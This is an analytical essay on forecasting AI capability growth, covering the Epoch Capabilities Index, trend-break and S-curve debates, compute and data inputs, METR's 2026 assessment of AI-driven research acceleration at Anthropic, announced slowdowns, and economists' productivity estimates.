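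Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o's ability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5. Both models would score above 99% if the difficulty were 0 and below 2% if it were 4, so those benchmarks would barely separate them.

A computer estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, adjusting them until the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models' scores link their tests. The method uses no release dates, so the researchers didn't build in the steady rise it finds over time.

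The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses numbers that are easier to read. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, so one point is one-twentieth of the distance between them.

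The effect of one ECI point on a test score depends on the test. On the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2, one point adds about 3 percentage points in the middle of the range and almost nothing near the top. Ho and colleagues also converted abilities into METR time horizons, and the conversion explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By that conversion, each ECI point lengthens the horizon by about 17%, so the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate fits made with 2025 data.

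Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index rose at 16.4 points a year from August 2025. The two figures come from different versions of the index and start at different dates, so the difference between them shouldn't be read as a 17% acceleration. Fourteen points a year corresponds to time horizons doubling in a little less than four months. That agrees with METR's estimate but only weakly confirms it, because the conversion came from METR's data.

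The index also rates every model on a single scale. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires understanding images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without adding any information. Few models have scored well on the newest and hardest benchmarks so far, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

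### Choosing a break date

Claims that AI progress has sped up compare two slopes, one before a chosen date and one after it. The abilities that Ho and colleagues publish show how much the date matters. The period in the table below always runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Each slope is the rise in ability between two models divided by the time between their releases.

| Date of the break | Units a year before | Units a year after | Acceleration |
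|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 4.9 times |
| October 2024 (new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.23 | 0.86 | 3.7 times |
| April 2025 (o3) | 0.44 | 0.45 | none |

The same scores can support both "progress has become nearly five times as fast" and "progress has not accelerated", depending on the break date. The late break shows no acceleration because it puts the fast months in the "before" period. The early break shows a large acceleration because scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Someone who picks the date after looking at the chart can get almost any answer in between.

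Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to all their frontier models and placed the break where the fit was best, instead of picking it by hand. The best break was April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after, an acceleration of 1.95 times. This is far below the 4.9 in the table, although the two break dates are only a month apart. The slope after the break is nearly the same in both calculations, but the slope before it is steeper when the line is fitted to all the frontier models than when it is drawn between GPT-4 and GPT-4o alone.

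Automatic searches for a break in a trend often find one that isn't there. Ho and colleagues ran theirs on artificial data in which progress never sped up, and it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise level and the observation window. On artificial data in which the speed of progress did double, it usually detected the change within two or three months. They recommend the method as an alarm that calls for a closer look.

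The result of METR's study at Anthropic also depends on the baseline. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports it, recent progress was about twice as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. That comparison period starts almost exactly where Ho and colleagues found their break, so progress was already fast. Compared with the slower years before 2024, the same recent pace would produce a larger multiple. The estimate also depends on which models are included, and rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the latest internal ones were added. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The public information isn't enough to recalculate the multiple with another baseline.

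### Exponential or S-curve

Everything so far assumes exponential growth, whatever its rate. Ge and colleagues, the University of Pennsylvania team behind the early plateau forecast, challenged this in February 2026. They fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models. Their fit placed the inflection point, where the curve is steepest, on 6 June 2025. On their measure, the S-curve's error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

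That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the two sides measure error differently. Ge and colleagues squared the errors in minutes, whereas METR squares the errors in the logarithm of minutes. Suppose a curve overshoots GPT-3.5's half-minute horizon tenfold and overshoots the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a fifth. The second squared error is about 60 times as large as the first when measured in minutes, but the first is about 160 times as large as the second when measured in logarithms. An S-curve fitted in minutes therefore follows the newest models closely and is barely affected by the early ones.

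METR's choice suits the data better, because errors in horizon estimates grow in proportion to the estimates. In the data Ge and colleagues used, the interval for GPT-5 ran from about half to twice the estimate, and such an uncertain recent reading shouldn't dominate the fit. Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They consider both the S-curve and continued exponential growth plausible.

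The forecast has fared badly. On METR's older suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection in early June implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Opus 4.6 came out within days of the paper with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. The newer suite gives somewhat higher estimates for recent models, but not by enough to close that gap.

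Ge and colleagues also had a more interesting version, which the February releases didn't refute. It treated a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, each following its own S-curve. One was the base model's ability, and the other was "reasoning", the step-by-step working that developers began to train into models in 2024. The base model's curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026. When several S-curves level off at different times, their product can look exponential until the last one flattens. This version matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and predicted a plateau afterwards.

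The reported Astra result and 3.6-month doubling time count against a plateau on that schedule. They don't rule out the general idea, because Ge and colleagues allow for a new breakthrough that starts another S-curve. But supporters could attribute any further growth to a new breakthrough, so the idea is testable only if they say in advance what would count as one.

### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

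Someone who fits an S-curve to a trend that is still speeding up will get a ceiling, but the number means very little. An S-curve has the formula

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(d − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the date of the inflection point. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula is almost the same as

h ≈ K·e^(−rm)·e^(rd)

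This is exponential growth. The data can determine r and the product K·e^(−rm), but not K and m separately, because a high ceiling with a late inflection can produce the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early one.

Three curves can all double every four months early on and pass through 16 hours today, even if one has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of 1,600 hours, and one has a ceiling of 160 hours.

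| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,600 hours | Ceiling of 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 8 months ago | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 4 months ago | 8.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Today | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| In 12 months | 128 hours | 120 hours | 75 hours |
| In 24 months | 1,024 hours | 628 hours | 140 hours |

The curves never differ by more than about 10% over the past year, but two years from now the highest value is seven times the lowest. A fit to past data is unlikely to identify the right curve, because the top of every model's interval in METR's January data is more than 2.5 times the bottom. METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve because small differences in the data would lead to very different ceilings.

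The same table shows why the good exponential fit is weak evidence that no ceiling is near. The curve that levels off at 160 hours, and so never reaches a work-month, would have fitted the past year's data just as well.

### Testing the shapes on later data

A fairer way to compare the curves is to fit each one to early data and check how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curve shapes and four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

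On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The lines for METR's horizons are fitted to the logarithm, so they represent exponential growth. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

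Epoch AI's test supports an acceleration around 2024, but it provides little evidence about a plateau, because none of the eight shapes was an S-curve and the researchers constrained several of them so that they could only speed up. Ge and colleagues agree with those who project exponential growth that reasoning models drove the recent growth, but disagree about what happens once that source of growth matures. Comparing curves fitted to 2023–2026 data cannot settle that disagreement.

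Scott Alexander argues in the Astral Codex Ten essay that anyone who can't model the causes of a slowdown should fall back on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process of unknown cause will typically last about as long as it already has. In one common version, a trend that has run for T years has an s/(T + s) chance of ending within the next s years. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so T = 7, and the trend has an even chance of lasting seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

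This is a sound reply to people who predict a plateau without giving a reason. The 22% figure is much weaker, because it depends on the starting date just as the acceleration estimates do. Alexander measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, and Ho and colleagues date a change to April 2024. By late November 2026 the faster trend was about 2.6 years old, which gives a 43% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a slowdown or a further acceleration, and Lindy's Law can't be used to predict which.

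## What drives the trend and what could bend it

AI scores have risen steadily because companies kept adding chips, money, researchers and better methods. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that companies will keep adding these inputs at the same pace, or that more of one will make up for less of another. Fitting a curve to past scores can't test that assumption, so a forecaster has to look at the inputs.

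### Compute, money and power

Training compute has the longest record. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Chip efficiency improved more slowly, so the electrical power needed for the largest training runs roughly doubled each year. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pace has held. Costa found no compute estimate for any closed system released in 2026.

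Revenue helps to pay for this growth. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in the part of 2026 he covers. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, because its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year and 6.4 times in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

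Eightfold annual growth can't last long. At that rate, an industry with $50 billion in revenue would pass $25 trillion in three years, around a fifth of today's world economy. Unless AI has made the economy far larger by then, spending growth has to slow within a few years. Power stations, grid connections and chip factories also take years to build, so a shortage of any of these could slow the growth of compute even while funding is available.

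### Better methods and more data

Developers also learn to get the same results from less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Multiplying this by the yearly growth in training compute gives the growth in "effective compute", which by these figures was a factor of 11 to 14 a year.

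If training compute stopped growing but methods kept improving 2.8-fold a year, the ECI would still rise by about 6 points a year, compared with 14 now. This rough estimate assumes that the current rise comes entirely from effective compute and that every tenfold increase is worth the same number of points. It is probably too high, since researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also use compute. The 2.8-fold estimate also comes mostly from the period before developers began training models to reason step by step.

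Data could run short sooner. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever worked. This produces new training material without new human writing, but it works best where software can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. A shortage of text could therefore slow progress in other kinds of work while scores on coding tests keep rising.

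### AI's part in the research

AI is also now used to develop AI. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude, its AI model, now writes much of the code. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, measures the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by the company's own models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

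A share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI does a fraction s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With s at 26%, the overall speed-up is at most 1.35, even if the work Claude leads takes no time. A tenfold speed-up requires s to be at least 90%. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the figure for August could be higher than 1.35. But Todd's extrapolation holds only if the remaining 74% is about as easy to hand over as the first 26%, and people usually hand over the easiest work first.

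### The feedback argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion is that AI progress depends on research effort, and better AI adds to that effort, which produces still better AI sooner. But each further gain may take more effort than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

A small model shows how the two forces compete. Call a "step" the amount of progress that a company used to make in a year. Let e be the factor by which each step multiplies effective research effort, and c the factor by which it multiplies the effort needed for the next step. Then

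time for the next step = time for the last step × c/e

If e is larger than c, each step takes less time than the one before and progress speeds up. If c is larger, progress fades. If they are equal, it continues at a constant pace.

In the table, the company is already working at twice its old pace, so the next step takes six months. Each step then adds 50% to effective effort (e = 1.5). The cases differ only in how much more work each step takes than the one before.

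| | Cost rises 25% per step | Cost rises 50% per step | Cost rises 80% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months for each of the next four steps | 6.0, 5.0, 4.2, 3.5 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 6.0, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4 |
| Steps completed after one year | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Steps completed after two years | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

If each step takes 25% more effort than the last, the model predicts infinitely many steps within three years, so something it leaves out must slow progress before then. It leaves out the work that AI can't yet speed up, and it also leaves out money. If each step takes 80% more effort, a company could still keep its pace by adding 20% more effort from other sources at each step, since 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. The trend can therefore stay steady even if the loop would fade without more spending.

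After one year, the three cases differ by less than half a step, so someone who observes only that AI has doubled the pace of research can't yet tell whether the cause is a runaway loop, a one-off gain or a fading boost.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the most detailed outside look at the loop of AI speeding up AI research in a working company. Anthropic had already said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

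According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR could examine scores of unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and internal surveys. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the speed-up met often with METR's team. METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public from it.

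The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on the index before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of data and method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement of a rough doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on the redacted evidence.

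When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. For a forecast about AI in general, 1.4 is the more natural starting point, though it could be too low because it presumably leaves out most other companies' unreleased models.

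The doubling surprised some people who had expected a loop. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Mowshowitz says METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one.

### How much of it is AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR's range for the overall multiple is 1.3 to 3, so even if the 80% is right, AI could be adding anywhere from about a quarter of the old pace to 1.6 times the old pace.

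METR is confident that a faster build-up of training compute, the obvious rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was still growing and probably still accounts for much of the progress, but it was also growing before October 2025, so it can't explain why progress sped up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have caused the acceleration. Rodriguez says these may have started it but can't account for how long it has lasted, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

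This is largely reasoning by elimination. METR attributes to AI what the other causes don't explain, so the 80% depends on how completely it identified and measured those causes. For example, compute for experiments is a different input from compute for training, and readers can't check how METR allowed for it.

Direct evidence from staff is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. METR (2026) had raised similar problems in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little information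 about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

A 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could still both be real. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 55% of the work 12 times and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the overall pace. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the overall pace would be only 2.2 times the original. The loop would then depend on AI taking over the other 45%, which might include choosing research directions or waiting for long training runs.

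METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life" in this area. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

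All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. If AI companies improve fastest at those tasks, AECI will overstate overall progress. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the multiple. But further automation of research could make the current estimate too low within months.

### What Anthropic redacted

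The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need these figures to estimate e and c in the model above. The public can see that progress has sped up but not how quickly further gains are getting harder to achieve, which determines whether the acceleration continues.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a real drawback of openness, but a company protecting its lead would make the same argument. Government inspectors or auditors bound to secrecy could check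 the evidence without passing it to competitors.

The arrangement had other weaknesses. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed both facts and acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it future access to companies.

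### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company said its models hadn't reached this threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. The private version's central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

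METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the threshold. An estimate of 1.97, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, does not show that the models were below the threshold of 2. The public report treated the threshold as a sharp line, which made the situation sound more settled than the measurements justified.

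On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

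The two documents don't conflict, because the card contains a judgement about what one model can do now and the filing contains a projection. There is also good reason to use a projection, since measuring a rate of progress takes months of scores, and a company that waits for proof of a doubling will learn of it long after it began. But outsiders can't check the forecast. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy.

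### People can bend the line

The inputs to AI progress depend on decisions, and in 2026 some companies began to talk about slowing down. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on risks could keep up, and that progress would "still seem fast". In a second essay on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security work wasn't far enough along by January.

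If time horizons double every four months and a six-week delay sets back all later progress by the same amount, horizons on any later date will be about a fifth shorter than they would have been. That change would be too small to see on METR's chart, where the uncertainty interval for a single model can span more than three doublings.

Anthropic's other measure directly delays the loop. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's recent internal models finished training only a month or two apart, according to The Indian Express, so a 14-day wait would keep researchers on the previous model for only slightly longer. They would often be two generations behind the newest model if the wait were 90 days, which would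 weaken the boost each generation gives the next.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the whole programme. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. The company had also told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month", before an essay discussed it. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. The critic still believes there was some delay, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. These objections are fair, so forecasters shouldn't subtract six weeks from their dates just because a company announced a delay.

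A slowdown at one company may not slow the frontier, because the trend follows whichever company is ahead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, while US President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Most dates produced by extending a trend assume that nobody interferes, so turning them into ordinary predictions requires accounting for the chance of a slowdown. For example, a forecaster might give full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 a 60% chance if work continues unhindered and a 20% chance if there is a serious slowdown. If the two situations are equally likely, the overall chance is 40%.

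Forecasts can also influence decisions they don't account for. If warnings about 2027 persuade companies or governments to slow down, a missed date won't show that the forecasters misread the trend. Forecasters could use this to excuse any failed prediction, so they need to say beforehand what would count as interference, such as a halt of at least three months at every leading company.

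## Abilities that present systems lack

A forecaster can extend a trend only if scores change over time. If every AI system scores zero on a task, the scores don't show whether the first success is one year away or twenty. Researchers call this a floor effect, and it hinders any forecast about an ability that AI doesn't have yet.

Suppose the best model solves none of the 100 tasks on a benchmark. Its true chance of solving each task could be 1% or 0.0001%. The table uses the curve behind the ECI to convert such chances into waiting times, assuming an invented benchmark with a slope of 3 and the growth rate that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024.

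| True chance of solving each task | Chance of scoring 0 out of 100 | Time until models solve half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 4.5 years |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 6.7 years |

A score of zero would be unsurprising in all three cases, but the waiting times differ by up to four and a half years. These times assume that the benchmark belongs on the same scale as the others. If the benchmark's tasks need an ability that the index doesn't track, the calculation gives no date.

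Scores slightly above zero can be more misleading than zeros, because readers can extrapolate from their slope. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 4, the ECI formula predicts 0.1% for GPT-4o and 1.7% for GPT-5, which came out 15 months later. A straight line through those two scores reaches 50% after another 38 years, whereas the formula reaches it after two. Real scores can also rise quickly from near zero, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

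Erdil bases his case against extrapolation on this problem. He accepts that past trends are often the better guide to tasks that AI systems already do with some competence. For tasks they can't do, or do very badly, he thinks forecasters should ask how hard the task itself is. His examples in March 2025 were remote work and robotics. Neither had a good benchmark, and he expected that extending the scores at the time in a straight line would put success decades or even centuries away. He also expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't do yet, so he thinks forecasters who only extrapolate will greatly underestimate its effects.

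### Rules drawn from the AI of the day

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations, and judged about 47% of US employment to be at risk. In a passage Erdil quotes, they say that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. On this view, computers would do best on problems that people could specify and where success was easy to check. Within a decade, language models were doing many tasks for which nobody had written rules, using computations that nobody fully understood.

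The passage may not represent the whole study. A case study submitted to REF, the UK's assessment of university research, describes Frey and Osborne's work as an attempt to cover what earlier research had missed, including machine learning and the automation of non-routine tasks. Part of their rule has also held up. Although checkability was a poor guide to what AI could never do, it predicted fairly well what AI would do first, since models have improved fastest on tasks where software can check the answers.

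In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2016) gave executives a different rule of thumb, that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than one second of thought. He wrote that almost all recent progress came from supervised learning, in which software learns from many examples to turn an input into a simple response. A photo tagger, for instance, needed tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures.

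Ng's article included a table of what AI could do. Erdil notes that it omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which by 2025 were the abilities people thought of first. Ng had described the AI of his time and warned that a breakthrough might come, though he saw no clear path to one. An executive could have relied on the table to plan for 2017, but would have missed the main uses of AI by using it to plan for 2025.

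A forecaster could instead have treated Ng's one-second rule as the start of a trend. Going from one second to 16 hours takes 15.8 doublings, which AI models completed between November 2016 and May 2026, at about one every seven months. METR measured the same rate for its time horizons from 2019 to 2025. The match is partly luck, because Ng had in mind tasks like spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, while METR mostly tests software work. Nobody knew the growth rate in 2016, and even with the right rate, a forecaster could have predicted only how long the tasks would be, not that they would include programming.

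The economists who spoke of "prediction machines" failed to foresee that a good enough predictor of text could also write a working program. Their phrase does fit today's language models literally, because training starts with predicting the next piece of text.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Erdil sees the same mistake in a well-known economic forecast. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that year. He relied on a standard result called Hulten's theorem. For small changes, it makes the productivity gain for a whole economy equal to the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Erdil reconstructs the inputs as follows:

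- Large language models could automate about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages.
- Automation would be worth its cost for only 23% of those tasks, a share that comes from a study of computer vision.
- Labour costs on the automated tasks would fall by about 30%. Labour makes up about half the cost of these tasks, so the total cost would fall by about 15%.

The gain over ten years is then

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.69%

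Erdil's own result is 0.8%, because he converts a 15% cut in cost into a 17.6% rise in productivity (1/0.85 = 1.176).

The 20% is the input that most directly holds AI's abilities at their present level. It leaves out every task that needs an ability large language models (LLMs) lacked, so Erdil considers the result a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better" and a poor one for AI ten years later. But raising only that input changes the result less than his criticism suggests, as the second row of this table shows.

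| Case | Tasks AI could do | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's reconstruction | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| More abilities | 60% | 23% | 15% | 2.1% |
| Cheaper AI | 20% | 60% | 15% | 1.8% |
| Larger savings | 20% | 23% | 40% | 1.8% |
| All three changes | 60% | 60% | 40% | 14.4% |

Each change alone roughly triples the gain, and together they multiply it by 21. Even an AI that could do every task would add only 3.5% if the other two inputs stayed the same. The forecast of a small effect therefore depends on AI staying limited, expensive and only moderately useful at the same time. Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate as the changes get larger, so the last row is only a rough estimate.

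Other economists have changed one input at a time. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with 42% of jobs exposed to AI. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, so the 42% isn't directly comparable with his 20% of tasks.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, updated the estimated savings per task instead. He gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, and randomly assigned them one of 13 AI models or none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. Putting such gains into Acemoglu's framework, Merali estimated that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in ten years. That figure appears to leave out the adjustment for tasks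 not worth automating. If only 23% of the tasks are worth automating, the estimate falls to 4.6%.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to measure an ability that has barely appeared. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, the gain was $0.34 a minute and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Merali cautions that participants had only an ordinary chatbot with limited tools, so the design may understate what the models could do on such tasks. A forecast of the value of agents based on the $0.34 figure could therefore be too low.

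### Acemoglu's side

The main estimate in Acemoglu's paper was that AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66%. He lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments behind it mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expected smaller savings in harder tasks, where success depends on context and has no clear measure to learn from. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still expects about 0.55%.

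He also denies assuming that AI's abilities would stay at their 2024 level. According to Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon*, he based the forecast on how AI might develop through the second half of the 2020s, and he calls it "no more than a guesstimate". Inc. Russia, summarising a recent essay of his, reports that the 20% is the simple office and cognitive work that AI could automate by the end of the decade. Judging by how electricity and computers spread, he expects companies to automate about a quarter of that within ten years, or 5% of all work. He admits that models have improved faster than he expected, but he thinks the forecast is holding up because he sees few applications that companies can easily adopt.

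This answer is stronger than Erdil's criticism suggests. Acemoglu's list of tasks grows until around 2030, while his forecast runs to 2034. If adoption is as slow as he thinks, leaving out the later years hardly matters, because an ability that first appears in 2031 would add little to output by 2034. Erdil's objection is much stronger for longer forecasts, but Acemoglu doesn't claim to have one. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu* reports that he was asked on American television whether some human activities would stay beyond machines. He said that today they do, and that he doesn't know what AI will be capable of in 15 years. The headline refers to his worst case for the United States.

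### Reasoning from the brain

For abilities that AI lacks, Erdil starts from the human brain, the one system known to have them. The brain performs roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, per second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. The genome limits the size of the brain's learning algorithm to less than 100 megabytes. Evolution found that algorithm with much less than 10^45 FLOP, a ceiling he takes from the physical limits on computation. A neural network with the same resources and as much data as a person sees in a lifetime should then be able to do any mental task a person can.

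AI developers already have the compute they need to train and run models and, for most tasks, the data, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil doesn't know how much compute it will take to find one, so he spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from the total developers have used so far (between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP) up to 10^45. He expects that total to grow 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, which would cover three of those orders of magnitude.

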